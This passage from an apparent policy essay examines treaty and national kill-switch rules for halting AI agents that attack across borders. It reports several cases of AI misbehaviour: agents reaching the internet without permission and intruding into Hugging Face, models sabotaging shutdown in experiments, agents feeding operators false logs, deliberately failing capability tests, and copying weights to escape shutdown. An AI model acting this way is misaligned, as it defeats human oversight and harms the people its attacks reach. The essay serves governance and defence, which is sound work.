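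None of these explanations involves the voting rule, which heavily favours the requesting state. An easy vote is evidently not enough to make governments use a procedure that amounts to a public accusation. The right may still have deterred some violations, although nobody can measure how many. By analogy, an AI suspension clause reserved for catastrophes might never be used. Governments would probably find it easier to invoke a clause they had already used for drills and for minor pauses that involved no allegation of bad faith.

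A finding of fact also does not guarantee that anything changes. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, OPCW investigations proved that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014, but the other members tried for a decade to bring it into compliance and failed. In 2025, a new Syrian government pledged full co-operation. B in the hospital case has less reason to resist than Syria had, because B only hosts somebody else's system, while Syria was itself the violator. If the agents belonged to B's own intelligence service, an international ruling might achieve as little as the OPCW's findings did during that decade.

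### Capture, delay and staffing

Large powers can dominate an agency without a formal veto, for instance by paying for it. In the agreement by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council's members fund the regular budget, appoint the Director-General, and can recall them. The version from If Anyone Builds It spreads the budget across all members and requires a two-thirds majority to appoint or remove the Director-General, which gives the Director-General more independence.

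The test-ban treaty has more developed rules for its council, dividing the 51 seats among six regions. At least a third of each region's seats go to states chosen for their nuclear capabilities and their contribution to the monitoring system, and one seat per region rotates alphabetically among the states that have waited longest. The major powers can expect to sit on the council most of the time, but none has a veto. A state that falls two years behind on its financial contributions loses its vote, so a large contributor cannot withhold money indefinitely and still vote. An AI agency could copy these rules, using computing capacity in place of nuclear capability. It still could not force a large power to obey an order, but a government that ignored one would have to break its treaty commitment openly.

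Delay is a more serious problem for AI than for chemical or nuclear weapons. The agents spread through Hugging Face's clusters in about the 12 hours allowed to the chemical weapons council, and the test-ban council's 96 hours is more than seven times as long as that spread took. Some of the time in those treaties is for moving inspectors and equipment, which a suspension order does not need. The time for collecting votes is harder to cut, since representatives have to consult their capitals.

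Administrative neglect can cause further delay. Chemical weapons inspectors need visas, agreed points of entry and radio frequencies, and the Convention obliges its members to arrange these in advance. The OPCW reported that by the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not designated a point of entry and 107 had provided no records of radio frequencies. An AI agency would need less paperwork, but it would need a contact at every large data centre who can be reached at night and can tell a genuine order from a forged one. The chemical weapons record suggests that many governments would not arrange this unless somebody tested it regularly.

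The international body would also need staff who can interpret an agent system's logs within hours. The OPCW had about 100 inspectors when Bertha wrote. The OPCW reports that a seven-year limit on inspectors' employment makes it hard to keep the right mix of skills, and that permission to rehire former inspectors, granted in November 2024, has noticeably helped. An AI agency would have to compete with much richer employers for a small group of people. Scher and colleagues put the number of researchers at the top AI companies at around 5,000. Borrowing staff from those companies would fill the gap but would often mean asking people to judge their employer or its competitors. But the agency may not need many people at once. Three investigators carried out METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion, though they worked after the event and without a deadline of a few hours.

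### A duty panel that acts first

A small panel could issue the first order and leave the full council to confirm it later. The MIRI draft already has a similar procedure for changing rules, though not for halting a particular system. The Director-General may immediately change the computing thresholds, the size of clusters that need monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. In the agreement by Scher and colleagues, a single council member can block approval. In the version from If Anyone Builds It, the council spends up to 24 hours seeking consensus and then decides by a majority of those present and voting, so a vote of 20 to 12 would keep the change in force.

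Giving the suspension power to several people would be safer than giving it to one official. The members could approve a pool of perhaps 30 specialists in advance and keep five of them on call, replacing anyone from A, B or C. An order would need three of the five votes. The panel could order only a reversible pause of named workloads, and its order would expire after 72 hours.

In the hospital case, C files its request at two in the morning. The panel compares C's connection records with the data centre's logs and gives the governments of A and B an hour to point out a mistake. At four o'clock it orders the operator to freeze one account. C waits two hours longer than if it could give the order itself, but a panel with no stake in the result has checked both sets of records. The council then has three days to decide whether to continue the freeze, as long as the test-ban treaty allows for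 a decision on a progress report.

Abstentions are also a problem in the confirmation vote. Suppose again that 20 members of a 51-member council want to continue the pause, 12 do not, and 19 abstain. If the order stands unless 26 members reject it, the pause continues, and a weak case could survive because too few members care enough to end it. If the order lapses unless 26 members support it, the pause ends, and C loses its protection because too few members care enough to keep it. The best compromise is probably to require a majority of the votes cast, with at least half the members voting. The pause would then continue by 20 votes to 12, and C would have to persuade most of the voting members to extend it.

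This design reduces the delay but adds other risks. Five people working at night can make mistakes, and C might send them selected or forged records. Governments would also try to influence who joins the pool. The limits on what the panel can do keep most of these errors small, but the panel still depends on B. B's law must require the operator to obey, and B's officials must act if the operator refuses. A government with a capable regulator may also ask why five foreign specialists should decide something that its own officials could check just as quickly, with better access to the site.

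## Leaving the decision with the host state

The most modest version of the clause would let B's regulator decide whether to suspend a system. B would keep its power over systems on its territory, but would promise to maintain the laws and equipment it needs to stop them and to answer foreign requests by a fixed deadline, with reasons if it refuses. C would have no right to a halt, but B would be able to order one and would have to reply to C's request.

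Existing law already offers some support for this approach. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, which arose after British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of other states. Governments disagree about how far that duty extends to computers. But in 2015 a group of UN experts agreed on a voluntary norm close to the hospital case, under which states should respond to appropriate requests to mitigate malicious cyber activity that comes from their territory and targets another state's critical infrastructure. The modest clause would make this norm binding and add a deadline.

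States have accepted a similar procedure for sharing evidence. Members of the 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime keep a contact point open at all hours, preserve computer data when another member asks, and give reasons when they refuse assistance. The convention covers criminal investigations and creates no duty to halt a program, so it is only an analogy, but it shows that governments will promise to answer quickly if they may still refuse.

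B's officials can also find out which clinics depend on a customer's account, and the operator will recognise their order as lawful. The other two rules rely on B for enforcement anyway, so it may be simpler to let B decide.

The promise to maintain a power to stop systems would change more than it seems to, because only three of the forty instruments in Perez's survey provide for stopping an AI system in operation. *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a legal guide on the website of the British industry association NEPIC, explains that Britain's Export Control Act 2002 could restrict transfers of AI technology abroad but would not directly prevent a British company from using British technology. A host state with similar laws might want to grant a well-founded request but find that no official clearly had the authority to stop the system.

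### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a bill that sets out in detail how a government could acquire that authority. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The announcement from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), also cites the June order against Anthropic, for which the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law".

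The bill applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update the definitions every year.

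These limits would leave gaps in the hospital case. If the company in A is a small firm that runs its agents on somebody else's model, it falls below the revenue threshold, although the model's supplier may be covered and could cut off the firm's account. A data centre that only rents out servers is probably outside the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, whereas the Hugging Face intrusion involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

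Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to issue rules through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The rules would require each covered company to be able to stop the system from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down. Suspending one account would be enough in the hospital case, as long as the agents depend on a service the company controls.

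Lieu's office says the bill would establish a graduated framework, from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown, but the text only obliges the Secretary to consider requiring one. The possible steps include slowing the system's output, limiting its users or computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. That last step could protect a clinic in B that relied on the suspended system. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

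Only the Secretary may issue an emergency order, and only after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a covered incident has occurred. The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must then preserve the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its telemetry (records of how it has been running), notify users as far as it can, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The department checks this by audit, inspection or other forensic review, and the Secretary reports to Congress. The preserved weights allow the system to be restarted, and the telemetry allows people to check later whether the order was justified.

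Penalties can reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company at the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so defying an order could cost it almost 15 times what it earned by staying online. The largest developers earn far more, so the fine would deter them less.

Under the bill, a company that receives an order at noon on a Monday has until noon on Wednesday to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and it must comply in the meantime. If it files at the last moment, the Secretary has until noon the following Monday to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days from the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule.

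In late November 2026, Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress begins in January. If that fails, the bill will lapse and somebody will have to reintroduce it. Lieu's prospects may be better then, because Democrats will control the House and he will hold their fourth-highest post there.

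### A procedure for foreign requests

If B had a law like this one, it would have the power to stop many systems, but C would still have no procedure for asking it to do so. The bill does not mention requests from other states. The Secretary could choose to act on one, since the definition of a covered incident does not require the harm to occur in the United States. But no official would have to receive the request, assess it or reply, and the Secretary would not have to consult the State Department. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident to Homeland Security, which would have no duty to pass the report on to a foreign victim.

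A treaty could fill this gap with a few provisions, which in plain words might read:

1. Each state keeps an office open at all hours to receive requests, and tests the connection with the other members twice a year.
2. The requesting state identifies the system as precisely as it can, describes the harm, supplies its evidence and asks for the mildest measure that would stop the harm.
3. The host state confirms receipt within an hour and orders the operator to preserve the model and its records, whatever it decides later.
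4. The host state gives harm abroad the same weight as harm at home.
5. Within 12 hours the host state halts the system, takes a milder measure or refuses. If it refuses, it gives specific reasons and says what further evidence could change its mind.
6. The host state informs the requesting state and the developer's state of what it has done, and both keep the technical details confidential.

The deadlines are illustrative, and whether silence should count as consent is a separate choice. Twelve hours is a long time in a fast-moving attack, so B would often need to act before it finished checking. The graduated measures in the American bill would help. In the hospital case, B could slow the suspected account as soon as C's connection records matched the data centre's, then spend the rest of the day asking the company in A what its agents were doing.

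The fourth provision is the most demanding for B. A government can easily promise to answer the telephone, but its officials work for its own citizens and will not naturally weigh a hospital in C against a large employer in B. Frazier and Klaassen (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear who would trigger the kill switches that lawmakers want, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. If officials have no clear test even for emergencies at home, they can more easily find a reason to refuse a foreign government's request.

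### The British amendment

*"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), a proposed amendment to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would have put the duty on data centres. It would have allowed regulations giving a minister the power to shut down a data centre, or an AI system it uses or deploys. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that AI had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure in important networks, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed the amendment with eleven co-sponsors, including Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent members.

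Data centre operators would have to install whatever equipment they needed to comply, maintain secure channels to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. Failure to comply with the regulations would be a criminal offence. If the minister reasonably believed an operator was committing it, officials could close the premises or turn the systems off themselves. The operator could challenge these measures in the High Court, which could cancel them or order compensation. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown. Before resuming operations, the operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another.

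For a host state, this design has some advantages over the American one. It applies to the data centre, whoever owns the model, and its secure channels and exercises could serve foreign requests as well as domestic orders. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records Sobel's argument in the Commons on 16 June that having data centres in Britain allows the government to regulate them. But he wrote the clause to protect Britain. A system counts as used or deployed only if it is available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to providers of essential services, so the power might not cover agents that ran in London and attacked only C's hospitals.

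According to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, the bill passed its third reading in the Commons without a division. Lords and MPs continued to call for a shutdown power, but the Cabinet Office rejected the idea on 11 September, saying that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*, 2026). A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere (reproduced in Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). The BBC added that the government's opposition made the proposal unlikely to become law. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that switching off access would do little to protect a country from superintelligences built in the United States.

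The government's reason is good when the dangerous system runs abroad. It is weaker for a system in a British data centre, which the clause would also have allowed the minister to shut down. A treaty could also answer the government's objection, because each member would halt systems on its own territory to protect the others.

In October the government sought information instead. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a government amendment of 19 October meant to help officials understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. The new commitments would also restrict international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. If C is not one of these partners, Britain might investigate an attack on C's hospitals and be unable to tell C what it had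 found. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a new government clause that would let Britain regulate AI companies anywhere in the world, with broad discretion to inspect them and test their platforms. Britain might then learn more about foreign AI systems, but the host states would still control the data centres.

### The right to cut off communications

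States have long reserved the power to interrupt communications that cross their borders. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that co-ordinates telephone, radio and data networks, has more than 190 member states. Article 34 of its 1992 constitution allows each member, in accordance with its national law, to stop a private telegram or cut off any other private telecommunication that appears dangerous to the security of the state or contrary to its laws, public order or decency.

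Article 35 goes further and lets a member suspend international telecommunication services, entirely or only for certain countries or kinds of traffic, if it immediately notifies the other members through the ITU's Secretary-General. Under Article 36, members accept no responsibility towards users of these services, particularly for claims for damages.

Traffic between a data centre and a foreign hospital is a private telecommunication in the ordinary sense, although the drafters were not thinking of AI agents. B could therefore cut the data centre's link to C without breaching the ITU constitution, as long as its national law allowed this, and C could do the same at its own end. Neither step would halt the agents, which might find another route or another target. The articles give each state the right to cut such links but do not require it to do so at another state's request, so C can point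 out that B has this right but cannot demand that B use it.

The wording of Article 34 is also too broad to copy. Almost any government can find something contrary to public order, and the Egyptian government cut off most of the country's internet access during the protests of January 2011. A clause for AI emergencies would need a much narrower test.

The notice requirement in Article 35 is more useful, because a host's power to suspend can hurt foreign customers as well as protect foreign victims. The June order against Anthropic cut Britain off without warning, according to NEPIC. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, quotes the European Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, as saying the EU wants to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over its critical systems. Chavez thinks Washington cannot promise never to cut off its allies, but could adopt clear rules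 for doing so. A duty to notify every state with many affected users would be a sensible start, although advance warning might sometimes alert the people controlling the system.

### A duty to warn and a duty to stop

Unlike a duty to stop, a duty to warn requires a government only to share what it knows, not to act on it. An incident notification arrangement between the United States and China, proposed in September 2026, would provide such warnings. If B warned C that agents were loose in one of B's data centres, C could disconnect its hospitals sooner and would know whom to call, but the agents would keep running until B decided to halt them.

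Nuclear treaties contain both duties to notify and duties to stop. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted after the Chernobyl disaster, requires a government to promptly tell other countries what happened, when and where if an accident may affect them. It does not require the government to shut down a reactor. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union went further. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war and, if the weapon was its own, to make every effort to render it harmless. The two hostile powers could accept this duty to stop because each would carry it out itself, and neither gained any right to touch the other's weapons.

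Warnings are easier to promise because they burden the host less, but the host can only give them if it knows that something is wrong. During the Hugging Face intrusion, the victim noticed the attack before the developer understood its own part in it. A clause for AI would also need to let C warn B, which is in effect what a request does.

National reporting rules alone will not produce an international warning. The American bill's 15-day report goes to the company's own government. An amendment in the June debate on the British bill would have given the national cyber incident team 72 hours to share technical information about AI incidents with the AI Security Institute, another British body. Either report could help a foreign hospital avoid serious problems if someone had a duty to forward it.

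### Slow, unwilling and complicit hosts

C might follow every step of this procedure and still get nothing. B may be slow or unwilling to help, or its own intelligence service may be running the agents.

The most common problem with comparable procedures is delay. A review group appointed by President Obama found in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to fulfil foreign requests for evidence under legal assistance treaties. Those requests involve courts and privacy rules that an emergency pause could often avoid, but the delay also reflected a shortage of staff. A treaty deadline will not reduce such delays unless the host state pays people to meet it, which is a good reason to include regular tests.

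An unwilling host can refuse and still comply with the clause. During the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia, many of which appeared to come from Russia, Estonian prosecutors asked Russia for help under a legal assistance treaty. Russia replied in June, after the attacks had ended, that the treaty did not cover the request. If B was hostile, C would probably fare no better under a modest clause, although it would at least learn of the refusal while the attack was still going on.

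An early refusal helps C because it can stop waiting and turn to the developer's state, to other governments or to its own defences. If B explains that C has identified the wrong account, C can correct the mistake. Once C has made the request, B can also no longer claim it did not know what was happening on its territory. If the *Corfu Channel* rule applies to computers, the request strengthens C's case that B has broken the law by doing nothing.

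B might give empty reasons, since "national security" can be cited for almost any refusal. A treaty can make this harder. In 2008 the International Court of Justice ruled on France's refusal to send Djibouti a case file about the death of a French judge. Their treaty allowed France to refuse in order to protect its security, but required it to give reasons. The court accepted the refusal but found that France had broken its duty to explain it, and added that merely citing the treaty's security exception would not have been enough. Djibouti received neither the file nor any money, and the ruling came more than three years after its request.

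Such a judgment would not have helped C's patients. But the promise to give reasons was legally binding, and a government that expects to defend its reasons in public may look at the evidence more carefully before refusing. Repeated bad refusals would also give other members grounds to stop placing their systems in B's data centres.

If B itself is running the agents, its officials will deny it or call the operation lawful, and the request will show them what C has discovered, so C might reasonably hold back its best evidence or not ask at all. A modest clause is almost useless in this case, and the other two rules would do little better. The clause is most useful where B has no stake in the attack but is embarrassed, disorganised or worried about lawsuits, as in the hospital case.

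## What a suspension order can reach

All three rules end with an order that somebody has to carry out. The Brown University paper *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) criticises American policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it. A treaty could have the same fault. An order sent to a party that cannot stop the agents will fail, whether C, a council or B's regulator issued it.

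### The layers of a system

The AI model behind the agents in the hospital case may run beside them in B's data centre, or on a supplier's computers in another country. The servers need a building, a network connection and electricity. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls these layers "intervention levels". Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the parties with technical control of the switch, who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology.

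The table applies this idea to the hospital case, with a fourth state, D, where a model supplier may be based. The times are rough and assume that each party is willing to act.

| Layer | Who controls it | Likely state | Time needed | What else would stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user's account or access key | The model supplier or cloud company | A, B or D | Seconds to minutes | The customer's other work |
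| The hosted model | The company that hosts it | A or D | Minutes to days | Every customer's use of the model, perhaps worldwide |
| Rented cloud capacity | The cloud company | Servers in B, head office perhaps elsewhere | Minutes | Other programs on the same servers |
| The whole data centre | Its operator | B | Minutes to hours | Every customer in the building |
| Electricity from the grid | The utility or grid operator | B | Hours to days, because of legal delays and backup power | Every customer in the building, and perhaps others on the grid |

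B has the most control over the measures at the bottom of the table, which are also the bluntest. Suppose the agents run in B but use a model hosted in D. The most targeted measure is for the supplier to revoke the company's access key, which stops the agents wherever they are running without shutting down the data centre. But B may have no power over a supplier in D. If only host states give advance consent, they may shut down servers when revoking a key would have been enough. The clause would work better if each member also promised to pass orders to the model suppliers and cloud companies governed by its law.

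Measures at the same layer can also differ greatly in breadth. A network measure can block one address or many, and an infrastructure measure can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, as Feldgoise and colleagues point out. Software measures can be more selective. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

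The companies at the top of the table can act faster than any treaty procedure. Axios reports that, since the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI has required responders to pause suspicious activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

Roberto Baldoni, the first head of Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency, wants governments to use this speed. In an article for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, he proposes that they authorise companies in advance to take narrow, reversible measures on systems they control, such as revoking access or suspending a program. Entering a third country's infrastructure would still require government authorisation. Under such a rule, the operator in B could freeze the suspected account as soon as it saw C's evidence,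 before B's officials decided. It would probably do so only if B's law protected it from a lawsuit by the customer.

Broader measures can harm the people they are meant to protect. The June order against Anthropic, for example, cut off access for Americans as well as foreigners. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is rapidly becoming integral to American critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. If C's hospitals rely on the same model as the agents attacking them, withdrawing it from everyone could harm the hospitals further.

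### Cutting the power

Colgan and colleagues put disconnection from the electrical grid last on a ladder of six responses, because it is the least precise and the most costly. On the first five rungs:

1. The developer or the company using the system detects the problem.
2. The developer or cloud provider voluntarily disconnects the system or revokes its credentials.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
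4. The operator shuts down the data centre.
5. The authorities force internet carriers and exchanges to cut the data centre off.

Each of these can fail. The agent may hold credentials that nobody knows about, or copies may be running on computers the developer does not control. The operator may be unwilling or hard to reach, and one missed network path may keep the agent connected. Several failures could easily occur together, because a capable system could cause them by deceiving the people who would order a shutdown or by giving them false records.

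Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful when a moderately dangerous system runs on identifiable hardware. In an emergency that threatened civilisation, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. In their illustration, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. The firm notices nothing because the agent supplies it with false logs. The developer cannot intervene because its licence gives it no control over the adapted agent or the hardware. The illustration closely resembles the hospital case, except that it does not involve a border.

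The paper identifies five reasons an order to cut the power could fail even in this favourable scenario, including the difficulty of locating the agent, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainties. The agent is hard to locate because running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it.

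American officials have no quick legal way to order a power cut. If the companies will not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. According to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026), grid rules do not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial facility, and the agent might copy itself elsewhere before a court order took effect. The Brown paper covers only American law, and other host states may have wider powers. But a government that promises by treaty to cut the power should first check that its own electricity law allows it.

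Backup power would often keep data centres running despite the order. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent cases in which it did so after data centres lost their grid connection. Northern Virginia, which has a very high concentration of data centres, has had at least three large events of this kind. On 22 July 2026 a power line there failed, and data centres using about 3,800 megawatts disconnected themselves and switched to backup generation, according to PJM, the regional grid operator. PJM recorded similar events of about 1,500 megawatts each in July 2024 and February 2025.

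NERC sets reliability standards for the North American grid. Its *Incident Review* reports that data centre owners confirmed their sites had moved to backup systems in the 2024 event. Most of that load stayed off the grid for hours. According to Power Magazine, equipment inside the data centres counts voltage disturbances, typically switches to backup after three within a minute, and keeps the site there until somebody reconnects it by hand. Nobody was trying to stop the computers in any of these events, but a deliberate cut would set off the same kind of equipment, so a utility that disconnected B's data centre would probably only start the site's generators.

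Some data centres need little or no power from the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that one risk analysis firm tracks 12 projects that are meant to rely mainly on on-site power, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity. A small off-grid data centre in Virginia kept running on diesel generators when its gas turbines failed for 24 hours in July.

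A power order would stop the computers only if it also covered the generators and batteries, and shutting those off requires either the co-operation of people inside the building or force against them. If they co-operate, B can tell them to shut down the right servers instead, which is quicker and lets them save the model and the logs first. Cutting the grid supply is useful mainly against an operator who refuses to co-operate and has little fuel.

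### Copies and published weights

An order addressed to B can stop only the agents running in B. Even a large model can be moved quickly, because its weights are a file. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can transfer in about 13 minutes. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips have enough memory to run a model of that size, and the MIRI draft would leave clusters of up to 16 of these chips unmonitored.

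Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that shutting down a system is unlikely to work if it can establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and order the shutdown. Advance consent speeds up the order but not the detection. It also doesn't help if the agents learn of the request and leave while B is still checking it, so the parties would have to keep requests confidential.

If a supplier hosts the model, agents can move by copying only a small program and an access key, which takes seconds. This makes them harder to find than agents that take the model with them, but easier to stop, because the supplier can revoke the key and so disable every copy that uses it, in any country. The agents could then continue only if they had other keys or another model.

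That advantage disappears once the supplier loses control of the weights because they were stolen, licensed to a customer or published for download. If they were published, an order to B halts only one of perhaps thousands of copies. The developer cannot shut down the others, and A's government cannot recall the file. Whoever was running the agents can rent servers in another country, load the same weights and start again. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* notes that open models also make detection harder, because people can use and modify them with little oversight.

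Halting one copy may still be worthwhile. Most users of a published model do no harm with it, and C needs to stop only the agents that hold its hospitals' passwords. If those agents all run in B, freezing them interrupts the attack, and C can change the passwords before anyone restarts the agents elsewhere. The suspension may also give C enough time to restore the patient records.

A suspension order is much less likely to succeed once a system has spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers some extreme responses: electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools. Vermeer thinks they are unlikely to work reliably. A treaty that gave B's consent in advance would add very little in that case.

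A clause is therefore most useful when C can name the site, every copy is in a member state, and the agents depend on a hosted model or a large cluster that they cannot quickly replace. It would also help against a careless company, which is unlikely to restart its agents elsewhere after a government has told it what they were doing. It would do little against a determined attacker who has the weights and can pay for servers in a state outside the treaty, and it would do nothing while the source of the attack is unknown.

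### Drafting for the narrowest measure

A suspension order should name the layer it applies to and identify the particular account, servers or copy of the model. An operator told only to "halt the system" has to guess, and a frightened one might close the whole building. Feldgoise and colleagues list what the people issuing an order may need to find out:

- where the incident is coming from;
- which measure, or combination of measures, would halt it with the least disruption;
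- who controls that measure, and how to contact them;
- how anyone will check that it has worked.

The reach of a suspension order depends on the type of incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the supplier can restrict his access. Suspending an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once, and more co-ordination.

The clause should therefore require the narrowest measure that is likely to work, which may not be the mildest one available. If it required the mildest, B could spend the night trying one step after another while C's hospitals stayed offline. An order could also authorise the next step in advance. For example, the operator would disconnect the servers if freezing the account had not stopped the attack within 30 minutes.

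These measures work only if companies have built and practised them. The American bill and the British amendment would each have placed that duty on some companies, and a treaty could require every member to place it on its model suppliers, cloud companies and data centres. The treaty would have to set the size of the smallest site covered. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes using computing capacity to decide which data centres to oversee. This suits large training runs better than agents already in use, which may run at sites below the threshold. A reasonable compromise would be to ask small sites only for a contact who answers at night and the ability to freeze one customer's account, and to ask large sites to hold full drills. In a drill, C could send B a request to freeze a dummy account, and both could time the response.

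Finding the right person can take longer than the shutdown. ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI, warns in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that a developer who notices a serious problem in another company's system might need hours, days or longer to reach the right people and persuade them to act. A contact list would remove the need to search for these people, though not the need to persuade them. It should record who at each company can act, which layers they control and which state's law governs them. The drills would show which entries were out of date.

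In the hospital case, suppose the operator in B freezes the account at four in the morning and the attacks continue. The operator sees in its logs that the agents were using a model hosted by a supplier in D, and the supplier finds the same access key in use from two other countries. D is a treaty member, so its office passes on the order, and the supplier revokes the key by half past four. The remaining agents lose access to the model and the attacks stop, with no effect on the data centre's other customers. If the agents had been running on published weights in those two countries, there would have been no key to revoke. C would have needed a separate order for each country, and if either had stayed out of the treaty, C would have had to return to disconnecting its hospitals and asking for help.

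## What should trigger a suspension

Even if C knows which account to freeze, it has the right to freeze it only when the trigger is met. How strong the evidence for that trigger must be largely determines how many false alarms the host state will have to tolerate.

### Four kinds of trigger

Harm that has already happened is the easiest trigger to check, but it is also the last to occur. Anyone can confirm that C's doctors cannot open patient records, which proves that there is an attack but not that the system in B is behind it. Lawmakers also tend to set high thresholds for harm. California's 2025 law on advanced AI defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis from the California Assembly. A forum post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, gives a similar threshold for the emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress. C's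 hospitals could be offline for a week without reaching either threshold.

Dangerous behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, self-copying, breaking out of a test environment or hiding activity, can appear earlier. OpenAI had at least three such signals before the agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and others reaching the internet without permission. After an alert on 27 June, the staff on call let the test continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the package service. OpenAI took the service offline and made repairs but resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. A trigger based on behaviour could have given more than six weeks' warning, but only to people inside OpenAI.

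A model's behaviour is harder to interpret than actual harm. Perez reviews experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs in order to finish a task. In a benchmark built from realistic, harmless scenarios, the rate of shutdown resistance was about 16 percent. The high-pressure scenarios are artificial, the models often suspect they are being tested, and nobody knows how common the behaviour is in ordinary use. A lack of alarming behaviour is not reassuring either. As *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, a developer might train a model to stop trying to escape, or might accidentally teach it to try only when nobody is watching, and both would lead to fewer reports.

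Measured capability gives the earliest warning. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own safety rules. According to Perez, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, while development continued. A company may reasonably apply such a very low standard of proof to itself, but it would be a poor reason for one state to halt another's system, because every leading model might meet it and most uses of those models harm nobody. Models can also deliberately fail capability tests. A capability finding is better used to require safeguards or an inspection than to trigger a suspension.

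The last trigger is a failure to allow verification. The MIRI draft, for example, requires members to power off hardware they cannot show to be in permitted use. Chemical plants often do something similar, moving to a safe state if a safety system loses its signal. A refusal to open the logs is easy to prove and can come before any harm, but it is weak evidence of danger, since the operator may be protecting trade secrets or patients' privacy. It is most useful alongside other evidence. If C's connection records point to an account in B and the operator will not let anyone check it, C has a much stronger case than either fact would give it alone.

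### What the AI Kill Switch Act counts as an incident

The American bill combines harm and behaviour. In the text introduced in the U.S. Congress, a "covered incident" is any of the following, if it occurs outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

1. sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
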